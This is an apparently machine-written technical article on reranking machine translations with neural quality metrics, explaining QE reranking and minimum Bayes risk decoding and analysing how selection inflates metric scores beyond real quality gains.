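# Reranking machine translations with neural quality metrics, and how selection overfits the metric

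## How a translation is chosen from many candidates

A machine translation system usually outputs one translation per sentence, but it can generate many different ones. In reranking, the system generates *n* candidate translations, called the candidate pool, a separate program called the quality metric scores them, and the system outputs the candidate with the best score. Researchers call this quality-aware decoding, and it is now common practice. Most current metrics are themselves neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in the recent general translation competitions at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, used reranking, either to pick their outputs or to build their training data.

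The reason for going to this trouble lies in what a translation model does by itself. Given a source sentence *x*, the model writes a translation one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along the sentence, or adding their logarithms, gives the probability of a whole translation *y*:

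$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding means outputting the most probable *y*. Systems can only approximate this, because there are too many possible translations to check. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, note that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revisits the choice. Beam search keeps *k* partial translations instead of one, where *k* is called the beam size. At each step it extends each of them with every possible next token, ranks all the results by their probability so far, and keeps the best *k*, stopping when the top one is complete. A small beam size typically finds considerably more probable outputs than greedy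 decoding does; Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, give 3 to 5 as examples.

### Why the most probable translation is often a bad one

A wider beam searches more thoroughly, but it improves translations only up to a point. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam size on eight language pairs and found that in almost every case quality peaked and then fell, mainly because wider beams gave shorter translations. The best size ranged from 4 for Czech–English to around 30 for English–Romanian. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, tried a beam of 1,000 on a Russian–English system. It scored more than 20 points lower than with a beam of 10 on BLEU, a word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 100, and 37.3% of the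 outputs from the wider beam contained no words.

Stahlberg and Byrne then determined what an exact search would find. Each added token can only lower a translation's log-probability, so the search can safely abandon any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far. This pruning made exact search feasible, though slow, for 2,169 English–German sentences.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the most probable translation | Empty outputs |
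|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model gave its highest probability to an empty translation for about half the sentences. A bigger and better-tuned model reduced this share to 25.8% of the test set. Beam search gives decent results partly because it fails to find the most probable translation.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, replicated the finding on a Chinese–English model (57.7% empty) and offer an explanation that applies even to a perfectly trained model. Correct translations have to share probability with each other, while a bad string in the training data may share it with only a few others. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but with probability ε the training data contain one of 10 equally likely bad strings instead. Each good translation then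 has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad string ε/10, so a good translation is the most probable output only if ε is below 1/3. If a long text has 2<sup>100</sup> acceptable translations, ε has to be below about 8 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. Each good translation's share shrinks as their number grows, which fits Stahlberg and Byrne's result that the empty translation was the most probable for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

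Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how thinly their models spread probability across translations. They drew 1,000 random translations of each source sentence and added up the probability of all the distinct ones. On text similar to the training data, the total averaged between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the language pair. They argue that because probability is so spread out, the single most probable translation is close to arbitrary, and a sensible decision rule should use the whole distribution.

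*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a more ordinary failure than empty output. A German sentence reports that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", meaning roughly that anyone could have seen it coming. Beam search produced the literal "with announcement", with a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator wrote "predictably", which the model scored at −18.1. If these are natural logarithms, the model gave the bad translation about four million times the probability of the good one.

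Despite this, beam search is still used. It does better than a single random sample, and *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports the same for translation with large language models, though it is somewhat slower. Reranking, however, selects from a pool of candidates, so it needs a pool that contains a good translation and a way to identify it.

### Filling the pool

The simplest pool is the list of translations that a wide beam search ends with, but these candidates tend to be near-copies of one another. Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking*, compared beam lists of 128 candidates with pools of 200 random samples. The beam candidates scored higher on average, but the best of them scored lower than the best sample. They used samples because reranking outputs only the top-scoring candidate.

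Sampling means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Plain sampling (also ancestral sampling) uses those probabilities as they stand, and its trouble is the long tail of unlikely tokens. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, show one step of an English–German translation at which only five tokens out of 32,000 had a probability of 2% or more. The rest, nearly all of them useless, added up to 21.4%. Plain sampling would pick one of these about one time in five. A translation made of 20 such steps would avoid them all with probability 0.786<sup>20</sup>, which is under 1%. (Most steps are presumably less uncertain than this one, but a single bad token can ruin a sentence.)

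Several methods therefore cut off the tail before drawing. Top-*k* sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, which is too many when one token is clearly right and too few when dozens would do. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some fraction *p*, such as 0.9. When the distribution is flat that set can be large: the 2023 paper shows a step where it takes almost 400 tokens to reach 0.9. Epsilon sampling, from Hewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, uses the bluntest rule of all and discards every token whose own probability falls below a threshold ε:

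$$P'(y_t) \propto \begin{cases} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})^{1/\tau} & \text{if } P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \ge \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here τ is the temperature. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and make the samples more varied, and values below 1 do the reverse.

Epsilon sampling seems to work best for translation, where the source sentence leaves only a limited number of sensible next words. In the 2023 experiments, professional translators rated outputs selected from pools of 1,024 samples. On all four language pairs, they gave higher ratings to epsilon sampling with ε = 0.02 and τ = 1 than to plain, top-*k* and nucleus sampling. The method is now common but not universal. Chen and colleagues drew up to 512 plain samples per sentence, and *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) used 50 nucleus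 samples.

The number of candidates needed varies by sentence. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 candidates per sentence and then resampled smaller pools from them. For one small translation model, a pool of 128 gave about 60% of the sentences at least 95% of the improvement available from the full 1,024. The other sentences needed a larger pool to get that far. The study measured improvement with the neural metric COMET, which it also used to select translations in half of the experiments, so the result is better evidence of how long scores keep rising than of how long translations keep getting better.

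### Metrics, and the human ratings they try to predict

The older metrics are lexical, meaning they count overlap with a human reference translation. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises outputs that are too short. chrF compares runs of characters instead, which suits languages where words change their endings a lot. Both are fast and need no training, but they give a correct translation a lower score when its words differ from the reference.

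Neural metrics are supposed to fix that. COMET, by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, takes three texts: the source, the candidate and a reference. A multilingual language model turns each text into a series of vectors, one per token, a pooling layer merges these into one vector per text, and a further network converts the result into a score; *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) lays out the pipeline. The developers trained versions of it on three kinds of human judgment, among them "direct assessments", in which a rater gives a translation a number from 0 to 100. BLEURT, another metric that learned from such ratings, uses the candidate and the reference without the source. MetricX is Google's extension of BLEURT and won the WMT metrics task in 2022. The newest version, which *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes, builds on the Gemma 3 language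 model and works with or without a reference. (MetricX scores count errors, so lower is better. COMET and BLEURT run the other way.)

The metrics above require a reference translation, which a system doesn't have when it translates a new sentence. Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation from the source text alone. Most QE metrics are closely related to the metrics above, and they include COMET-QE, the later CometKiwi, and MetricX-QE.

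QE metrics do surprisingly well without a reference translation. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (Tomani, Vilar and colleagues, 2024) lists correlations with human scores for individual English–German segments from WMT 2023. MetricX-QE reached 0.63, slightly above MetricX with a reference (0.59). BLEU reached only 0.19 and chrF 0.23, even though both used the reference, and a translation model's own probability reached 0.21. These figures are strong evidence for ranking candidates by a QE metric rather than by probability, though the metric still leaves much of human judgment unexplained.

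The human scores come from two main procedures. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark every error in a translation and label it by type, such as accuracy or fluency, and by severity. A weighting then turns these marks into a score. Freitag's group at Google counts 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation, so a translation with one major error and two ordinary minor ones scores 7, and lower is better. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes et al., 2022) instead uses 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors and reports a score for which higher is better. MQM scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each was calculated.

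Error Span Annotation (ESA) is less detailed. Annotators mark the stretches of text that contain errors, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. WMT (2026) ranks this year's automatic metrics by how well they correlate with scores from a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators judge competing translations together.

### The selection rules

QE reranking is the simpler rule. Write *C* for the candidate pool and *q*(*x*, *y*) for the score that a QE metric gives to candidate *y* as a translation of *x*. The output is the candidate with the highest score:

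$$\hat{y}_{\text{QE}} = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\max}\; q(x, y)$$

Scoring the candidates takes *n* calls to the metric, one per candidate. The method is the same as best-of-*n* sampling in language models, with the QE metric as the reward.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets round the missing reference in a different way. Ideally one would score each candidate against all the translations that human translators might write, weighted by how likely they are to write them, and output the candidate with the best average. Those translations are not available, but the pool is, and if the model is any good the pool resembles them. So each candidate takes a turn as the hypothesis while the others stand in as references. With *u*(*y*, *y*′) for the score that a reference-based metric gives to *y* when *y*′ is the reference:

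$$\hat{y}_{\text{MBR}} = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{\substack{y' \in C \\ y' \neq y}} u(y, y')$$

In many papers, each candidate also serves as its own reference, which makes little difference in a large pool. The model's probabilities still affect the choice indirectly, because a probable translation appears several times among the samples and, unless duplicates are removed, counts several times in the average.

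MBR compares every candidate with every other, so it takes about *n*² metric calls. For a pool of 1,024 candidates, that is about a million calls per sentence, against 1,024 for QE reranking. The difference hardly matters with BLEU or chrF, because each call takes very little compute. With a neural metric, as Tomani and colleagues stress, each call is a pass through a large network.

Fernandes and colleagues tested two refinements. The first is tuned reranking, which replaces the single QE score with a weighted sum of several:

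$$\hat{y}_{\text{tuned}} = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\max}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x, y)$$

Their features *f*<sub>k</sub> were four QE metrics and the translation model's own log-probability. They tuned the weights *w*<sub>k</sub> on a validation set with references, searching for the values that gave the selected translations the highest score on a reference-based metric such as COMET. Translating new text requires no references, only *n* calls to each QE metric.

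The second refinement uses tuned reranking to cut the pool to the top *m* candidates, then uses MBR decoding to choose among them. With a pool of 200, four QE metrics and a shortlist of 50, this takes 800 QE calls and about 2,500 MBR calls, whereas MBR on the full pool would take about 40,000. The shortlisted candidates should also serve as better stand-in references, because reranking removes the worst samples.

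Scoring no longer always takes the most compute, because generating candidates with a large language model can take more than ranking them. Chen and colleagues therefore generate candidates eight at a time and stop once the best score stabilizes. At their recommended setting, this made QE reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times faster overall, with little change in most automatic scores.

### An example with three candidates

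Take a pool of three candidates, A, B and C. A QE metric scores them 0.81, 0.79 and 0.84. For MBR, suppose that the utility between A and B is 0.8, between A and C 0.6, and between B and C 0.7. (The example treats utility as symmetric. A real neural metric can return a different number when the two texts swap roles.)

| Candidate | QE score | Utilities with the other two | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
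| A | 0.81 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.65 |

QE reranking outputs C, while MBR decoding ranks C last and outputs B, which has the lowest QE score of the three. A two-stage system that kept only the top two candidates by QE score would have discarded B before the MBR step.

The scores alone cannot show whether MBR or QE reranking chose the better translation. Suppose the source is the German sentence about the outbreak, A and B both contain the literal "with announcement", and C has "predictably". Then C differs from the other two only because they share a mistake, and MBR chooses wrongly. Suppose instead that C is fluent but leaves out a "not", and the QE metric does not detect the omission. Then C's disagreement with A and B is evidence of a real error, but QE reranking has no way to use it.

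QE reranking relies entirely on the metric's score for each candidate, without using the other candidates to check it. Tuned reranking relies on several QE metrics and on the reference-based metric used to set their weights. MBR decoding relies on both the translation model and a metric, and Freitag and colleagues' 2021 paper lists three ways it can fail. The model's samples may not resemble what human translators would write. The metric may be unreliable when its "reference" is a mediocre machine translation, because its developers designed it for human references. Even a candidate that would score well against human references may be a poor translation, because selection can find outputs unlike any the developers tested the metric on.

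The last of these applies to QE reranking just as much, and it means that selection can raise the metric's score more than it raises quality. WMT's organisers released automatic scores for the 2025 systems in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They cautioned that the ranking might be biased in favour of systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding, and they left the official ranking to human evaluators.

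## What metric overfitting is, and the arithmetic behind it

Metric overfitting happens when selection raises the selecting metric's score by more than it raises the quality of the translations. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* uses this term. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) call it metric bias in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* and describe it as a gain on the selecting metric and similar metrics that is out of proportion to the real improvement.

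Researchers can check for metric overfitting by measuring how much the selected translations improve over a baseline, such as beam search, on the metric used for selection, on other metrics, and in human ratings, which are the best available measure of quality. The 2022 study on quality-aware decoding measured all three gains over beam search, with annotators rating translations from 1 to 5. Its results include an example of each possible outcome.

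| Language pair and selection rule | COMET | BLEU | Human rating | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, MBR with COMET | 0.481 → 0.613 | 38.1 → 37.8 | 3.92 → 4.05 | rises |
| English–German (news), MBR with COMET | 0.580 → 0.636 | 36.0 → 33.0 | 4.28 → 4.27 | unchanged |
| English–Russian, QE reranking with COMET-QE | 0.536 → 0.621 | 23.9 → 20.3 | 3.62 → 3.25 | falls |

(In the Russian case COMET is a close relative of the selecting metric, not the selecting metric itself.)

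COMET rose every time, so a reader who saw only COMET couldn't tell these outcomes apart. If quality rises by less than the score suggests, selection is still worth doing, but the reported gain is too large. If quality doesn't change, the extra computation is wasted, and if it falls, users get worse translations than before.

It is easier to show that quality fell than that it rose by less than the COMET score suggests. COMET points and rating points are different units, so comparing them requires knowing how large a difference in ratings usually goes with a given difference in COMET between systems that don't select by COMET. Without that figure, the French result shows that selection improved quality, but not whether the COMET gain overstates the improvement.

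BLEU isn't a reliable check either, since it fell slightly for French, where annotators preferred the selected translations. This is a problem for definitions of metric overfitting that leave out human ratings. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inflation of the selecting metric at the expense of other metrics. It reports that on English–German, MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points and BLEURT by 3.3, but lowered BLEU by 0.5. The gains are uneven, but these numbers are consistent with any of the three outcomes in the table.

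### How it differs from ordinary overfitting and from noise

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that training has fitted a model's weights too closely to the training data, so the model does worse on new data. Reranking changes no weights in the translation model or the metric, though tuned reranking does fit a handful of weights and so can overfit in both senses. With metric overfitting, the score rises even on new text, because the system selects afresh for every sentence, but translation quality does not improve to match.

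Metric overfitting and ordinary overfitting are both examples of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the models that score language models' outputs, treats ordinary overfitting as the special case in which the measure is the score on a finite set of examples.

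A metric's random errors lead to overfitting only when the metric is used to select translations. Suppose the metric scores some translations too high and others too low at random. Over a test set of a thousand sentences from a system that doesn't select by the metric, these errors largely cancel, and the average score is about right. If the system picks the highest-scoring candidate for each sentence, the errors no longer cancel, because that candidate tends to be one the metric scored too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that an unbiased estimate becomes biased once someone picks the option with the best estimate.

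The standard correction, a Bayes estimate, pulls each score towards the typical value by an amount that depends on how noisy the score is. This makes the reported score more accurate but doesn't produce better translations, because shrinking every candidate's score by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. Metrics trained to predict human ratings presumably do some of this already, but by amounts that suit their training data, which mixes strong and weak systems and so varies much more than the candidates one model produces for one sentence.

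### Why quality rises by less than the score

The simplest model of the situation has the metric add a random error to the truth. Write *Q* for a candidate's quality, *Z* for the error and *S* for the score:

$$S = Q + Z$$

Assume that quality and error are independent across the candidate pool, that both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, and that the error averages zero. The average quality μ is then also the average score. Since the error has nothing to do with quality, the covariance of *Q* and *S* is just the variance of *Q*, and the correlation ρ between score and quality within the pool satisfies

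$$\rho^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

For normal variables, the expected quality of a candidate with score *s* lies on a straight line whose slope is Cov(*Q*, *S*)/Var(*S*), which here equals ρ²:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \mu + \rho^2 (s - \mu)$$

The other candidates' scores carry no further information about this candidate's quality, so the line holds for the winner too. Averaging over many pools gives the result:

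$$\text{gain in quality} = \rho^2 \times \text{gain in score}$$

The remaining share, 1 − ρ², is due to luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves the same identity for Gaussian errors and an approximate version for small, bounded errors.

Take ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7 as examples. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the correlation as ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of quality. A correlation of 0.7 therefore means that errors are about as large as the real differences between candidates (ε = 1.02), and a correlation of 0.3 means that they are more than three times as large (ε = 3.18). The winner of *n* normal scores lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for *n* = 5, and 2.75 for *n* = 200. If one unit is one standard deviation of quality, the gains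 over an average candidate are:

| Correlation ρ | Pool size *n* | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Quality gain as share of score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 3.88 | 0.35 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 9.15 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1.66 | 0.81 | 49% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 3.92 | 1.92 | 49% |

The worse metric produces the larger score gain because its scores vary more, which gives selection more error to pick up. With ρ = 0.3 and 200 candidates, over eight of the nine points gained are error. The share of the gain that reflects real quality is ρ² when score and quality are in the same units, but ρ when each is measured in its own standard deviations, which makes the split 30% quality and 70% error. Here ρ is the correlation among candidates for the same sentence, which can differ a lot from a metric's correlation over a whole test set.

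In this model a bigger pool always helps, though the metric gets worse at ranking the candidates that are left. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with Gaussian errors the correlation among the top scorers shrinks slowly towards zero as that group gets smaller. If ρ = 0.7 in the whole pool, it is only about 0.29 within the top 1%.

The gains in the table are over an average candidate, but evaluations usually compare selection with greedy decoding or beam search, which do better than an average sample. Suppose the greedy translation is one standard deviation better than the average candidate. Then selecting from 200 candidates using a metric with ρ = 0.3 gives translations that are on average 0.18 standard deviations *worse* than the greedy ones, while the score goes up by about 8. A noisy metric is enough to cause this. It could partly explain the Russian result above, since the study drew those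 candidates by nucleus sampling and compared the winners with beam search. A better test for a harmful error is to have people rate the winners from pools of several sizes, because Gaussian noise alone would not make quality fall as the pool grows.

### What it takes for selection to make translations worse

The Gaussian model rests on several assumptions, and it helps to know what each of them contributes.

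If a metric's errors are independent of translation quality, picking the highest-scoring candidate does no worse on average than picking one at random. Every candidate's error then comes from the same distribution, so a better candidate has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. This holds whatever the shape of that distribution.

The distribution of the metric's errors determines whether a larger pool keeps helping. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how average quality changes as the minimum score for accepting a candidate rises. If errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough ("light-tailed", as in a Gaussian), and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality ("heavy-tailed"), the gain eventually shrinks to zero, because nearly every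 very high score comes from a huge error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an intermediate case, which may be closer to translation because quality has a ceiling. When quality lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, average quality rises at first and then levels off, however strict the selection. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, and reserve "strong" for cases where further selection reduces quality.

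Heavy tails could therefore explain why quality rises and then sinks back, but not why it ends up below the average of the pool. For that, the error has to depend on quality. A simple correlation between the two isn't enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and let quality and error be jointly Gaussian with covariance *c*. For high scores, expected quality then grows in proportion to the score, with slope

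$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(Z) + 2c}$$

The numerator is the covariance of quality and score, so the slope is negative only if the metric is negatively correlated with quality, and nobody would use such a metric. A metric that works on ordinary candidates can do harm at the top only if the top scorers are unlike the rest. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors occur mostly with low quality, and the expected quality of the top scorers falls to the lowest possible value.

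Selecting for higher scores can lower quality even when the metric is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the metric is exactly right about candidates whose quality is more than one standard deviation from average. For the middling candidates in between, it adds an error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 4 is then over 500 times more likely to belong to a middling candidate with a large positive error than to an excellent one. Raising the cutoff from a score of 2 to a score of 4 lowers the average quality of the candidates above it from about 0.57 to 0.32.

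In translation, the most likely source of such trouble is a flaw that improves the metric score. Kovacs and colleagues give an example from Chinese. A customer has asked whether an order has shipped, and in the source sentence the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX chose a translation in which the seller says the item isn't in stock. This translation reads well, and MetricX gave it 0.26 error points, compared with 0.66 for the greedy translation. The human rater gave it 11 error points and the greedy translation 1.

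Suppose 2% of candidates carry a flaw that the metric reads as a large bonus. The chance that a pool of *n* contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is about 10% for *n* = 5 and 98% for *n* = 200. A flaw that hardly matters when the system draws one translation at random decides nearly every choice from a large pool.

To see the effect on quality, we can add the flaw to the better metric from before, with ρ = 0.7 among the sound candidates. We give each flawed candidate a quality of −3, three standard deviations below the average sound one, and a score of 6. The highest score among 200 sound candidates averages 3.9, so reranking almost always selects a flawed candidate if the pool contains one.

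| Pool size *n* | Chance of a flawed candidate | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 33% | 3.78 | −0.12 |
| 50 | 64% | 4.99 | −1.33 |
| 200 | 98% | 5.96 | −2.91 |

Selection helps with up to about five candidates. Adding more does increasing damage, even though the score keeps rising. The correlation between score and quality across all candidates, including flawed ones, is still about 0.35. Someone who checked the metric by its correlation with human ratings would conclude that it was imperfect but useful, which would be correct for choosing among five candidates.

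The numbers are invented, and a flaw this harmful that always gets selected is an extreme case. But the rise and fall requires only a flaw that is rare among all candidates, common among the top scorers, and bad enough to outweigh what selection gains elsewhere. Quality also rose and then fell in the reward-model study's experiments, and the study gives a similar explanation, that selection pushes outputs beyond the kind of text the scoring model was trained on. Kwa and colleagues likewise attribute such falls to dependence between error and quality, partly because the scores of the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

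### Two cases from the BLEU era

People optimised translation systems for automatic metrics long before COMET, and two of the older cases show what the definition includes and excludes.

Statistical machine translation, which neural systems replaced, ranked candidates much as tuned reranking does, with weights that developers tuned for high BLEU. *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2013) describes a failure of this process with PRO, a tuning method that learns from pairs of candidates which one should rank higher. An Arabic–English system tuned with PRO on the longer half of the tuning sentences scored 44.57 BLEU on the test set, compared with 47.53 when tuned with MERT, the older standard method.

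The cause was the "monsters" of the title, which were overlong candidates with BLEU scores close to zero. PRO is biased towards learning from pairs with a large difference in BLEU, and it keeps candidates from earlier rounds. After an early round in which the weights favoured longer output too strongly, the average length of the worse candidates in its pairs grew from 45 tokens to 261, while the references had about 53. Almost any other candidate is better than one of these, so the system learns very little from the comparison. Excluding pairs whose candidates differed in length by more than five tokens raised the test score to 48.09.

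This is not metric overfitting, because the target metric, BLEU, fell on the test set, and there were no human ratings to compare it with. The tuning objective did not cause the failure either, since another tuning method did well with the same objective (47.59). *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel, 2015) found that MERT picks up the verbosity of the tuning set, which is ordinary overfitting to data. The 2013 paper's review of earlier work describes a problem closer to metric overfitting. Tuning to metrics that reward covering the reference's words, such as METEOR, can make a system pathologically verbose, because the metric itself favours verbosity.

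The other case is Google Translate's neural system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports an experiment in which the developers trained models in the usual way and then refined them with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of translations that earn a high reward. The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it isn't reranking, but one can compare the same gains.

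On English–French, refinement raised the test BLEU of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 went from 4.46 to 4.44. This fits metric overfitting with unchanged quality, because the BLEU gain held on new text and raters saw no improvement. On English–German, single models gained about 0.4 BLEU on the development set but lost 0.07 on the test set. This looks like ordinary overfitting, or just noise, because the gain disappeared on new text.

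The raters judged only 500 French examples, and the paper offers three possible explanations for why their ratings didn't rise with BLEU: the small sample, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, and a mismatch between BLEU and quality. Moving from the older phrase-based system (37.0 BLEU, rated 3.87) to the neural system added 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have added about 0.14 points, but the rating fell by 0.02. The rate is only rough, because it comes from comparing two very different kinds of system, and 500 examples may not be enough to detect 0.14 points reliably. The developers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because they couldn't tell whether it improved the translations or only the BLEU score.

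## The first human evaluations of metric-based selection

Two early studies asked professional translators to judge translations selected using neural metrics. In a 2021 preprint, published in a journal in 2022, Freitag and colleagues at Google found that MBR decoding with BLEURT beat beam search. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared several selection rules and found that some improved translations, but the simplest, QE reranking with COMET-QE, seemed to make them worse.

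### MBR decoding with BLEURT

The Google group trained models of 375 million parameters to translate between English and German, in both directions, on about 57 million sentence pairs. For each sentence in a news test set they drew 1,000 plain samples and picked one by MBR decoding. They repeated the selection with five metrics: BLEU, chrF, two versions of BLEURT, and YiSi, which compares words by their language-model vectors and has no training on human ratings. The training data for the newer BLEURT included random sentence pairs, to make it better at recognising very bad translations. Nine professional translators then marked errors under MQM. The English–German results were:

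| Method | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Model log-probability | MQM error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.661 |
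| A second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.388 |

Only the two BLEURT versions were significantly better than beam search. The translations they selected were also far less probable. The log probability dropped from −11.5 to −24.4, a factor of about 400,000 if the logarithms are natural. The improvement went beyond style. With BLEURT v0.2, major errors from terms that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, major mistranslations from 70 to 58, and major omissions from 18 to 7.

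On German–English, MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 lowered the error score from 0.345 to 0.272, but the difference was not significant. Beam search already made few errors there. The human translation scored worse than every machine output, at 0.447, because it contained critical errors. A human evaluation in 2024 found no general gain from this kind of selection, so the English–German result doesn't hold for every system and language.

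The English–German table also clearly shows metric overfitting, even though quality improved. BLEURT v0.2 scores the translations selected with it above the human translation, which had less than a quarter as many error points. Replacing beam search with the human translation adds 4.0 BLEURT points and removes 1.64 error points. Replacing it with MBR decoding adds 7.4 BLEURT points and removes 0.37 error points. At the human translation's rate, a gain of 7.4 BLEURT points would have removed about 3.0 error points, so BLEURT overstated the improvement by a factor of about eight. This estimate is rough because BLEURT compares the human translation with another translator's version and may undervalue it for being worded differently, but the undervaluation would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

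The gain also depended on the translation model. The group repeated the experiment with a weaker model of 93 million parameters, this time asking three professional translators for a single rating from 0 to 6. For the large model, MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 raised the average rating from 4.47 to 4.67. For the small model, it lowered the rating from 4.31 to 3.55, although its BLEURT score rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5.

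A weak model can hurt MBR decoding by supplying poor candidates or poor stand-in references. To separate these effects, the group took the candidates from one model and the references from the other. The BLEURT score was 76.2 when the small model supplied only the references and 73.0 when it supplied only the candidates, so poor candidates seem to do more harm. However, no human raters evaluated these mixed outputs, and BLEURT was also the metric used to select them.

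Finally, the group reranked the large model's 1,000 samples with the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE, each the best QE metric in its year's WMT metrics task. The rating was 4.05 with the 2020 version and 3.44 with the 2021 version, compared with 4.47 for beam search. Some of the selected translations contained serious errors or had nothing to do with the source sentence.

### Comparing the selection rules

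Fernandes and colleagues compared QE reranking, tuned reranking, MBR decoding and the two-stage rule under the same conditions. They used two large models that had won the English–German and English–Russian news tasks at WMT in 2019, and two small models that they trained on a little over 200,000 sentence pairs each, for English–German and English–French. The baseline was beam search with a beam size of 5. They generated candidates by nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.6 for the large models and by a wider beam search for the small ones. The rerankers chose from 200 candidates, while MBR decoding chose from 50 because it requires more computation.

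The researchers scored more than 150 systems per dataset automatically, then picked four for human evaluation, one for each selection rule. QE reranking used COMET-QE, and the other three used COMET, either as the MBR metric or as the target for tuning the weights. The researchers chose these two metrics partly because the systems built on them showed the largest gap between neural and lexical scores. The human evaluation therefore covered systems where overfitting seemed most likely, and its results for COMET-QE may not be typical of QE metrics.

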